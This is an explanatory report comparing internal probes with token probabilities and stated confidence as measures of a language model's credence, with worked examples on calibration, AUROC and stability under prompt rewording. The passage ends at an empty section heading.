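# Are internal probes a more stable measure of a language model's confidence than its outputs?

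## What is being compared, and what counts as stable?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, state falsehoods as fluently as truths. Because their tone is little guide to accuracy, researchers try to put a number on how confident a model is that each claim is true. They can get this number in several ways, and it can shift when the prompt changes slightly.

Mahaut, Aina and colleagues (2024) point out in *Factual Confidence of LLMs* that someone who is certain that "Paris is a city in France" will not doubt that "Paris is a French city". The two sentences state the same fact, so a sound measure of confidence in that fact should give the same result for both.

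A readout is a procedure that takes a claim and returns a confidence score. For either wording, one can append "True or false?" and look up the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word, or ask how confident the model is and take the percentage from its reply. Both scores are forms of output confidence, since they come from what the model emits. One can also use a small classifier, or probe, to compute a score from the model's internal state, meaning the numbers that the network computes while it processes the sentence. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who trained such probes in 2023, argued that a score taken from inside the model should depend less on how a claim is phrased. Testing that idea requires deciding how to measure this dependence.

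### From text to a confidence score

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes how GPT-style models process them. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, sixty of them in the LLaMA model the paper examined. Each layer updates a token's vector using that vector and those of earlier tokens, but not later ones. So in "Paris is a French city", the vector at "city" can reflect the whole sentence, but the vector at "Paris" cannot reflect the word "French". The vector at one token after one layer is called a hidden state, and in a real model it has thousands of entries.

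To predict the next token, the model uses only the last layer's hidden state at the last token. From it the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary: a raw score, positive or negative, that is higher for likelier tokens. A formula known as the softmax then converts logits into probabilities that sum to 1. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give it as

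p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ_i exp(x_i / T)

where x_k is the logit of token k and T is the temperature, a setting that the user controls and that is typically 1 in training.

Suppose that after "Paris is a French city. True or false?" the model gives "True" a token probability of 0.60 and "False" 0.20, with the rest scattered over tokens such as "Yes" or "The". Researchers usually discard the scattered part and take the share of "True" in what remains, 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This normalized figure is P(True). At a temperature of 1 it depends only on the logit margin m, the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False":

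P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

A margin of 0 gives a P(True) of 0.5, a margin of 1.1 gives about 0.75, and a margin of 3 gives about 0.95. P(True) differs from the probability of the sentence, which combines the probabilities of its tokens. A clumsy phrasing of a well-known fact has a low sentence probability because people seldom write it that way.

Verbal confidence, the percentage or phrase that the model states, is ordinary generated text. The model picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns, so two runs of the same prompt can return different percentages. Some researchers use this randomness to estimate confidence. Keeling and Street explain that if a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies when asked who directed *Fight Club*, one can infer a confidence of about 95%. This method needs an open question, because a finished statement leaves no answer to sample.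 It also concerns a slightly different kind of confidence, that the model will answer correctly rather than that a given statement is true.

A probe is a separate, much smaller model that researchers fit to statements whose truth they already know. Its only input is a hidden state, often the one at a statement's last token, and its output is typically a number from 0 to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare probing to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes the claim they are contemplating. They also give a simplified example in which hidden states have two entries instead of thousands, so that each statement is a dot on a page, with the dots for true statements mostly to one side and those for false statements to the other. An arrow from the false cluster to the true one would be a truth direction, and a probe could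 score a new statement by how far along the arrow its dot fell. Although the probe does not receive the text as input, wording can still affect its score, because the model computes the hidden state from the text and a new phrasing moves the dot.

All these numbers are meant to estimate a credence, the philosopher's term for a degree of belief. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a person who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. One traditional interpretation uses betting. Someone with a credence of 0.8 in a claim would accept $80 as the price of a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. A language model cannot collect the payout from a bet, which Herrmann and Levinstein take as a reason to look inside it. A probe credence is a probe's score used as an estimate of the model's credence. The term does not imply that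 the model has credences, a claim Keeling and Street consider plausible but unproven.

### Separation, order and level

Discrimination and calibration are two older statistical ideas for judging a set of scores. *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* (Chen, Sahiner and colleagues, 2016) explains both for medical tests. Discrimination is the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones or, in this report, true claims from false ones. The usual measure is AUROC (AUC in the paper), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Calibration is how closely scores match the frequency of true claims. If scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the claims scored 0.8 are true. A common measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, sorts claims into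 bins by score and averages the gap between each bin's mean score and the share of its claims that are true.

Neither idea yet concerns rewording. For that, consider two true statements and two false ones, each in three wordings.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First true statement | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Second true statement | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| First false statement | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
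| Second false statement | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy at a cutoff of 0.5 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Rank correlation with A | – | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

Both true statements score above both false ones in every column, so AUROC stays at 1. This is stability of separation, and someone who checked only AUROC would conclude that wording makes no difference.

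Each score falls by 0.30 from A to B, so the order of the four statements is stable but the level of the scores is not. A rule that accepts every statement scoring above 0.5 accepts all four under A, including the two false ones, but gets all four right under B. Anyone who took the scores as credences would also have to conclude that a change of phrasing had turned mild acceptance of the first false statement (0.65) into mild rejection (0.35).

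From A to C, the average stays the same, but the two true statements swap ranks, as do the two false ones. Spearman's rank correlation, the standard measure of agreement between two orderings, is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the change in an item's rank and n is the number of items. Each statement moves by one place, so the correlation is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The swaps don't affect AUROC, because it compares only true statements with false ones. But they would matter for judging which of two true claims the model holds more firmly, or for deciding which of many doubtful claims a human should check first.

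Psychologists who follow patients over time make nearly the same distinction. *Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* (d'Huart, Seker and colleagues, 2023) separates mean-level stability, which concerns a group's average, from rank-order stability, which concerns patients' places relative to one another. A whole group can improve while its order stays the same. *Stick to your role!* applies the rank-order measure to the values that language models express, comparing contexts instead of dates. For a readout, though, a steady average is too weak a test of level. Wordings A and C both average 0.75 even though every score differs by 0.10, so stability of level has to mean that the individual scores stay the same.

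*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) defines a confidence estimator as robust to prompt wording if, for any two equivalent prompts, its scores for the same answer differ by no more than some small amount ε. To measure this in practice, the paper takes the standard deviation of each item's scores across prompts, averages over items and subtracts the result from 1. For the four statements, this gives 0.85 for the pair A and B and 0.95 for the pair A and C. C is therefore the milder change by this measure, but B is milder by rank correlation, so a report that a readout is "stable" is hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

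AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if a rewording preserves the order, it also preserves the separation between true and false statements. Small changes in level don't guarantee this. Suppose the true statements score 0.98 and 0.97 and the false ones 0.96 and 0.95, and a rewording assigns the same four scores in reverse order. No statement's score changes by more than 0.03, but AUROC falls from 1 to 0.

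Different kinds of readout are also hard to compare because their scales can differ. Chen and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. Halving every score's distance from 0.5, for example, changes the scores under wording A to 0.725, 0.675, 0.575 and 0.525 and reduces the drop between A and B from 0.30 to 0.15, although the readout carries the same information. Comparing a probe with P(True) by raw movement can therefore make whichever has the narrower range look more stable. One remedy is to divide the movement by the gap between the average true score and the average false score. Under A that gap is 0.30 before the halving and 0.15 after it, so the result is 1 either way.

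The extreme case of a narrow range is a readout that returns 0.5 for every claim, which is perfectly stable but useless. Xia and colleagues simulated such a readout on answers that were correct half the time on average, and it had no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.5. Another simulated readout returned each question's chance of receiving a correct answer, regardless of which answer it was scoring. It was also perfectly stable and well calibrated, and its AUROC was 0.83 because easy questions receive more correct answers than hard ones. But it would still give "Paris" and "Lyon" the same score as answers to the same question. Stability is useful only if the readout also separates true claims from false ones, preferably when they concern the same subject.

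### Three things that can change

"Rewording the prompt" covers at least three operations, and a readout may withstand one and fail another.

The wording of the claim can change, as with the two sentences about Paris. Mahaut and colleagues use paraphrases and translations, which they take to preserve meaning. If the claim is the same, the model's credence in it should be the same. However, it is difficult to make sure that the meaning has been preserved. With questions, rewording may also change the model's answer, and the confidence score then applies to a different claim. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that studies which change the prompt usually change the answer being scored as well.

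A request for confidence in the same claim can be worded in different ways. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, use three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) has the model pick from ten phrases, each tied to a range of probabilities, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). These formats do not share a scale. For example, a model that maximized its expected points in the answer-or-pass game would answer whenever its credence exceeded two thirds, so its choice shows only whether its credence is above that threshold. At most, then, we can expect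 different formats to put claims in the same order of confidence, and Ghosh and colleagues accordingly compare their formats by rank correlation.

A probe can be unaffected by this second kind of change, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. A request placed after the claim therefore cannot alter the hidden state at the claim's last token. A probe that takes its input there gives the same score whatever the request, even if the probe is worthless. This no longer holds if the request comes before the claim, or if the probe takes its input from the end of the whole prompt, where the model also produces P(True).

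Finally, the preceding context can change, whether it is earlier turns of a conversation, a passage to read, or an instruction to play a part. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a model may base its response on anything in its input, and even on what the input leaves out, so no prompt can provide a measurement free of context. A change in the score is sometimes correct, because credences ought to respond to evidence. An atlas entry placed before the claim about Paris is evidence for it, so the readout can rightly shift. A shift after a recipe for onion soup is a failure, because the recipe has no bearing on the claim.

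## How is a credence read from hidden states?

To build a probe, researchers choose a set of statements, a token and a layer, fit a classifier to the corresponding hidden states, and calibrate its score on held-out statements. The choices at each step can change the result.

### Choosing statements, a token and a layer

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements that a model was very likely to get right, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". Every statement in a set follows one template, so true and false ones differ in little besides their truth, but the true ones also tend to be more probable text. Across the city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gave the sentence, so a probe trained only on these could do well by tracking how predictable a sentence is. For negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because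 "France" is still the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in". When a probe is trained on both kinds, predictability is a poor guide to the labels.

To choose which token to use, Marks and Tegmark asked LLaMA-2-13B to judge the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then replaced the model's hidden states, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each replacement moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacements at the city's name and at the end of the prompt had large effects, as expected. So did replacements at the statement's last word and its full stop, where the model seems to gather information about the whole sentence. They chose the full stop because hidden states at the last word sometimes clustered by the word itself. For example, all statements ending in "China" clustered together, whether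 true or false.

Researchers usually choose the layer by fitting a probe at each one and keeping whichever does best on validation data, which are labelled examples left out of training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The best layers were roughly 60–65% of the way through the model, and probes on layers closer to the output did worse on new datasets.

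### Fitting the classifier

The most common classifier is logistic regression, which computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each entry by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ, known as the sigmoid, is the same one that turns a logit margin into P(True), but here w and b come from the researchers' labelled statements. Fitting looks for the values that minimize the average of

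−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A score of 0.6 for a false statement costs 0.92, and a score of 0.99 costs 4.6, so confident errors weigh heavily.

Marks and Tegmark also used a simpler probe that needs no such search. It subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements, μ₋, from that of the true ones, μ₊:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋, p = σ(θ·h)

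The vector θ is a truth direction, pointing from the false cluster to the true one. Logistic regression can find a different direction, w, in the same data. If a statement's topic also shifts its hidden state, along a direction not perpendicular to θ, logistic regression tilts w to cancel the effect of topic. This can improve its classification of similar statements, but w then no longer points from false to true. For new statements from the same source as the training data, Marks and Tegmark introduce a tilt on purpose by using σ(θ·Σ⁻¹h), where the matrix Σ describes how hidden states vary around the average of their own cluster.

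### Calibrating the score

The difference-of-means score lies between 0 and 1, but it need not be a probability, because it depends on the scale of the hidden states. Suppose θ is (4, 2) and a statement's hidden state h is (0.5, 0). Then θ·h is 2 and the score is 0.88. If every hidden state were half as long, θ would be (2, 1), h would be (0.25, 0) and the score would be 0.62, although the hidden states would still form the same pattern.

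In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) make this objection to many truth probes. They add that an uncalibrated score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe cannot tell true from false. Calibration alone does not resolve the ambiguity, because a useless probe can also be well calibrated, like the earlier readout that returns 0.5 for every claim.

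*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, a 2026 paper about verbal confidence, gives the formulas for two standard corrections:

temperature scaling: p′ = σ(logit(p) / T)

Platt scaling: p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + c)

The function logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) undoes the sigmoid. Researchers fit T, or Platt scaling's a and c, on a separate calibration set. With T = 2, for example, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81, 0.05 becomes 0.19, and 0.5 does not change. Platt scaling can also shift the midpoint through c. Some classifiers need such a step to produce probabilities at all. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) applies Platt scaling to support vector machines, whose raw score is a distance from a boundary. Both corrections change the scores but keep the statements in the same order, as long as a is positive.

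### Finding a direction without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced the labels with a rule of logic: a claim and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-no questions. For "Are cats mammals?" it forms one text with the answer "Yes" and another with the answer "No", and takes a hidden state from each. A classifier could separate the two by the final word alone. To prevent this, the method subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. It then fits a probe of the form σ(θ·h + b) that minimizes, on average over the questions,

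L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

where p⁺ is the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ that of the "No" text. The first term is zero when the two scores sum to 1. On its own, a probe could satisfy it by returning 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards decisiveness by pushing the smaller score towards 0.

Scores of p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the final score for "Yes", which is 0.85 in the first case. Scores of 1 and 0 give zero loss, but so do 0 and 1, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs, after a correction for favouring one answer, and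 83.7% for logistic regression with labels.

These figures measure accuracy, and the loss is less suited to measuring credence. Scores of 0.7 for a claim and 0.3 for its negation add up to 1, as they should, but they give a loss of 0.09, while scores of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes scores towards the extremes even for claims the model is unsure about, and Burns and colleagues list calibration as future work. A low loss also doesn't show that the direction represents truth, because other features that differ between a claim and its negation can produce one too.

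*How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) describes the two terms as penalties for incoherence and indecisiveness, and proposes extending the first to several phrasings of each claim. Suppose two phrasings score 0.9 and 0.7 and a negation scores 0.2. With squared distances, the nearest coherent credence is 0.8, the average of 0.9, 0.7 and 1 − 0.2, and training would penalize the distance of each of these three values from 0.8. The probe would then be trained to be stable under rewording, so a fair test of its stability would need phrasings not used in training.

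### What the label refers to

The labels used to train a probe determine what its output estimates. Mahaut and colleagues distinguish the probability that a given statement is true, P(T), from the probability that the model knows the answer to a question, P(IK). Other researchers train probes to predict whether the model's answers to a question will agree with one another. Answers can agree and still be wrong, as when a model replies "Sydney" every time someone asks for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

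| The probe predicts | Source of the hidden state | Label in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a statement is true | "Sydney is the capital of Australia" | False |
| Whether the model's answer is correct | The question, with or without the answer | Incorrect |
| Whether sampled answers agree | The question, with or without the answer | Agree |

Correctness probes often use the logistic formula too. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits one such probe to hidden states from before the model solves a question and another to hidden states from afterwards. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) uses the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of the completed answer. Xi and colleagues instead use the last token before the answer, once the model has finished reasoning. They trained their probe on 10,000 trivia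 questions, with another model grading the answers, and tested it on four sets of factual questions. On new trivia questions, the probe's expected calibration error for Qwen3-14B was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the model's stated confidence.

That probe mainly distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not. Among answers to the same question, it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one only about 65% of the time, little better than guessing. The probe is therefore partly like the simulated readout in the previous section that gave "Paris" and "Lyon" the same score. A correctness probe can be well calibrated and still provide little information about the model's credence in any particular answer.

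*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures agreement by sampling ten answers to each question and grouping those that mean the same, using a second model to check whether two answers imply each other. The entropy of the groups is −Σ q log q, where q is the share of answers in a group. Ten identical answers give 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.50, and ten different answers give 2.30. A logistic probe then learns to predict whether a question's entropy is above or below a cutoff. Sampling is needed only for training, because the trained probe can make its prediction from a single hidden state, even one from before the model begins to answer.

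In the Sydney example, only the agreement label reflects how firmly the model holds to its answer. The other two labels come from the facts, so a perfect truth probe would reject a false claim even if the model, assuming it has credences, were very confident in it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad raise a related problem with "The city of Bissau is in Congo". The claim is false, but researchers do not know whether the model ever learned where Bissau is. Training the probe on uncontroversial statements reduces the problem, because the model's beliefs probably match the facts. The two may differ when researchers apply the probe to harder claims.

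### True, false or neither

A two-class probe has no category for a claim about which the model has learned nothing. It can return 0.5, but it isn't trained to do so for unfamiliar claims, and their hidden states may lie far to either side of the decision boundary. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested two-class probes on statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false, even when an added procedure allowed them to abstain.

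Their alternative, sAwMIL, combines three classifiers that each separate one class (true, false or neither) from the other two. The classifiers use the hidden states of all the tokens in a statement, because the last token may not preserve the relevant information. A support vector machine first learns from whole statements which tokens best indicate the class. The highest-scoring tokens then receive the class label if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and a second support vector machine learns from the individual tokens. A fitted linear function adjusts each classifier's score, and a softmax converts the three results into probabilities. Conformal prediction then returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A set with more than one label signals uncertainty.

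Across 16 models and statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, sAwMIL classified more accurately than the two-class probes. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, as they would be if they lay on a single axis. The evidence for "neither" is weaker because every example of it contains made-up words, so a classifier might partly detect strange names instead of missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that these examples need further validation.

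When a probe gives three probabilities, it is also unclear which number to report as the credence. If it gives 0.4 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.5 to "neither", one could report 0.4, or 0.8 after excluding "neither" and rescaling. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use the probability of "true" without rescaling it, so "neither" counts against belief. They also compared two ways of estimating how well a belief holds up alongside other claims, one of which excludes "neither". The two rankings of beliefs correlated positively in every setting, but the values differed substantially. They regard the probe's probabilities as estimates of support for a claim, not as direct observations of a credence.

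### A probe for forecasts

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a model's stated probabilities on questions about news events. The main model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, is the open model Qwen3-8B further trained in forecasting. For each question in the OpenForesight dataset, it typically receives several news articles, reasons about them, and gives a short answer with the probability that the answer is correct.

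The probe predicted whether the model's answer would be correct. It took the hidden states of many tokens at layer 21 of 36, up to a late point in the reasoning, and summarized how their entries vary together. A linear formula and a sigmoid then turned this summary into a score. On 302 test questions with ten answers each, expected calibration error was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the probabilities the model stated. When the model stated a probability of about 0.93, its answer was correct 70% of the time, and at 0.75 it was correct only 44% of the time.

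The probe also had the lower error on other news sources. Its error was 0.064 against 0.089 on questions from Sky Sports, and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera, where both readouts did worse. Sarfati and colleagues also trained probes on two general-purpose models. The errors were 0.054 against 0.287 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 0.102 against 0.255 for GLM-4.5-Air.

On the main test, however, the probe and the stated probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage there was in the level of its probabilities, which recalibration can change. The probe had learned from tens of thousands of graded answers, while the stated probabilities were not corrected on a calibration set. In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues recalibrated the stated confidence of a model trained to report it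 well, which brought the error of that stated confidence slightly below the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). The probe still had the higher AUROC, 0.929 against 0.865 for the best output-based score. The forecasting result is therefore good evidence that probes can give calibrated probabilities, but weaker evidence that the hidden states held information missing from the model's stated confidence.

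### Why calibration is not stability

Calibration is a property of a group of scores, so individual scores can change while calibration stays perfect. Suppose a probe scores twenty claims in one wording. It gives 0.8 to ten claims, of which eight are true, and 0.2 to the other ten, of which two are true. In a second wording, two true and two false claims from each group get the other group's score. The 0.8 group still contains eight true claims and the 0.2 group two, so calibration error remains zero and AUROC remains 0.80, but eight of the twenty scores have changed by 0.6. The calibration results above cannot rule out such changes because they do not compare each claim's scores across wordings.

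Recalibration can also hide instability. If a new wording lowers every logit by 1, a score of 0.80 falls to 0.60. Refitting Platt scaling for that wording would add the 1 back and remove the shift from the results. To measure how far wording moves a probe's score, researchers have to keep both the probe and its calibration fixed.

Two teams could report different credences for the same model, even with the same wording, because they chose different labels, layers or tokens. The form of the classifier also matters. Sarfati and colleagues found that probes that weight tokens by learned importance separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were persistently overconfident.

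A probe's scores also depend on the share of claims in the calibration set that are true. Suppose that half are true and that a score of 0.8 is accurate there, which means odds of 4 to 1. In a new set where only one claim in ten is true, the same evidence from the hidden state gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. In Xi and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-14B answered 73% of the trivia questions correctly but only 7% of a harder set, and the probe's calibration error rose from 0.015 on the trivia questions to 0.075 on the harder set. On mathematics problems, the probe could still rank answers by how likely they were to be correct, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. Recalibrating on the new questions could correct the probabilities, but a model's credence that Paris is in France should not depend on which other claims the researchers put in the calibration set.

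## How much does output confidence change with the prompt?

A probe's score depends on how researchers trained and calibrated the probe. Output confidence needs no such training, but it can change with the prompt even when the claim stays the same. Prompt changes affect token probabilities and verbal confidence in different ways. How much they affect verbal confidence also depends heavily on how capable the model is.

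### Why a sentence's probability is not a credence

The probability that a model gives to a sentence is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it:

p(w₁ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a model how a coin landed, and the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "Heads", 0.2 to "The coin landed on heads" and 0.3 to "Tails". The two answers that mean heads have a combined probability of 0.7. Asking for a one-word answer could raise the probability of "Heads" from 0.5 to 0.7 without changing the model's confidence in heads. Wagner and Abend (2025) discuss this problem, usually called surface-form competition, in *Express Your Doubts*. One can add up the probabilities of all sentences that mean the same thing, but it is unclear how much of the probability of "probably heads" should count towards heads.

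Longer outputs also tend to have lower probabilities. Four tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.66, and ten give 0.35. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean (the nth root of the product), which is 0.9 in both cases. However, if one of the four tokens is unexpected and has a probability of 0.1, the geometric mean falls to 0.52, even if the word is a good synonym. Sentence probabilities also reflect what people choose to write down. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention the colour of a yellow one.

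P(True) avoids most of these difficulties, because the claim is part of the prompt and the answer is a single token. But Wagner and Abend's second objection applies to P(True) as well. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model that has to predict one toss, and aims to be right as often as possible, should always answer "heads". The probability of that answer is then 1, although the probability of heads is 0.6. Similarly, a model should always reply "True" to a claim whether its credence is 0.7 or 0.95, so P(True) would be close to 1 in both cases. On this view, much of what researchers call overconfidence in token probabilities is a category error, because the probability of giving an answer isn't meant to equal the probability that the answer is correct.

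Their formula shows how a prompt can matter even when beliefs stay fixed. In slightly simplified notation, the probability of response y is

p(y | prompt) = Σ p(f | prompt) · p(f(b) = y)

where b stands for the beliefs behind the response, f is a way of turning beliefs into a response, and the sum runs over the possible fs. One f picks answers at random in proportion to their believed probability, and another always picks the likeliest answer. Suppose the believed probability of "True" is 0.7. If a prompt makes the two fs equally likely, "True" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. A different wording that calls only for a best guess raises this to 1, with b unchanged.

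Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model directly for a probability, because a model that aims to be accurate then has a reason to report what it believes. They acknowledge that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but see this as a flaw in current models that further training could correct.

The argument shows that token probabilities need not equal credences, but they still might. Whether they do depends largely on training. A model trained to predict correct "True" and "False" labels does best by giving "True" a probability equal to the share of similar claims that are true, so its token probability could be a reasonable credence. Training that rewards single responses instead favours putting all the probability on the best one. Most chat models have had both kinds of training, so experiments are needed to find out how much their token probabilities depend on the prompt.

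### The same answer in different contexts

*Same Answer, Different Confidence* isolates the effect of the prompt. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered short questions from four datasets, for a total of 20 combinations of model and dataset. The experiment then kept each answer and its label (correct or incorrect) fixed, and computed the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities after each of three prompts.

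| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's message | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question in the user's message, "Answer:" at the start of the reply | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| A request for a short guess and its probability, then "Guess:" at the start of the reply | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The answers are identical in all three rows, but a rule that accepts answers scoring above 0.5 would reject most of them in the first context and accept most of them in the third. AUROC rose in all 20 combinations, which shows that the ranking of the answers changed as well as the level of their scores. The verbal confidence the models gave with the same answers had an AUROC of 0.702, so someone comparing the two readouts would prefer verbal confidence in the first two contexts and the token score in the third.

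The experiment also built up the third prompt piece by piece. When every reply began with "Guess:", adding an instruction to give only a short guess raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.58 and AUROC from 0.61 to 0.72. Surface-form competition is a likely reason, because the instruction rules out full sentences and so leaves more probability for the short answer. Adding the request for a probability to the otherwise complete prompt raised the average score from 0.66 to 0.73 without changing the separation (AUROC stayed at 0.76).

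When the models chose a lettered option instead of writing an answer, changing the context moved AUROC by only 0.04 on average and expected calibration error by 0.07. Much of this stability seems to come from telling the model what form its answer should take. All the multiple-choice prompts told the model to reply with a letter, and written answers were nearly as stable when both prompts asked for a short guess, with changes of 0.05 in AUROC and 0.11 in calibration error. P(True) also uses a one-token answer, but the experiment did not test it, so it may not be as stable.

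Answers also get higher token scores when they are scored under the prompt that produced them. Each model answered the questions twice, once under the prompt that asks for a probability and once under the prompt that asks only for a guess. When both sets of answers were scored under the probability prompt, the answers produced under that prompt averaged 0.187 higher than those produced under the guess prompt. When they were scored after the bare question, the two sets differed by only 0.008. The token score therefore depends partly on which prompt produced an answer, which has nothing to do with whether the answer is true.

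Larger models were no steadier. Moving from the first context to the third changed AUROC by an average of 0.29 for Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model tested, and 0.19 for the five smaller models.

### Verbal confidence in small models

Ghosh and colleagues tested whether a model's answers keep the same order of stated confidence when the prompt asks for confidence in a different format. They used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, five labels, and a choice between answering and passing. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions in each of six categories, three of factual recall and three of mathematics. Before running the test, they registered a target rank correlation of at least 0.60 between any two formats.

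| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and labels | 0.126 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Labels and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

All three correlations fell far short of the target. The answer-or-pass format changes more than the wording, though, because the model must make a decision under stated payoffs. The format also allows only two outcomes, so even if a model answered exactly the half of the questions it was most confident about, the rank correlation with a finely graded scale would be about 0.87. That ceiling is still well above the target, so the format alone cannot explain a correlation near zero.

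The numerical answers explain more of it. Of the 15,000, 13,121 were 90 or higher, which leaves little room to rank one answer above another. In 26.8% of these 13,121 cases, the model still passed when the format allowed it. Under that format's payoffs, passing makes sense only if the model's credence is below two thirds. So the model either did not state its actual credence or did not follow the payoffs, and models this small may well fail at both.

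The fairest comparison is between the number and the labels, since both are answers to a simple request for confidence. Their correlation of 0.126 is too low for either to replace the other in these models. It doesn't measure how much confidence would change between two prompts that used the same scale and differed only in phrasing.

Xia and colleagues measured how robust verbal confidence is to changes in the prompt, on a scale where 1 means no change in confidence. Robustness was 0.986 when they reworded the prompt that asks for the answer. It fell to 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence, so a typical score varied by about 0.09. Changing the scale or a few words lowered robustness less than replacing numbers with verbal expressions of confidence. Models of 32 billion parameters or fewer had the most trouble with a multiple-choice list of such expressions.

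The tone of the prompt also affects stated confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks and two question-answering tasks. Adding attitude cues such as criticism or approval to the prompt raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to the probabilities of the answer tokens. On the classification tasks, the correlation between stated confidence and these probabilities across individual questions averaged 0.135.

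Verbal confidence can also depend on how the claim is written, the problem that Wagner and Abend hoped to avoid by asking for probabilities. In another part of *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, the models rated answers that the researchers supplied. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the dataset's main spelling 0.114 more confidence than the first alternative listed. Across all four datasets, they gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. The models themselves usually wrote the main spelling, so their stated confidence seems to rise with the familiarity of the wording as well as with the truth of the claim.

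### Scores that are steady because they are stuck

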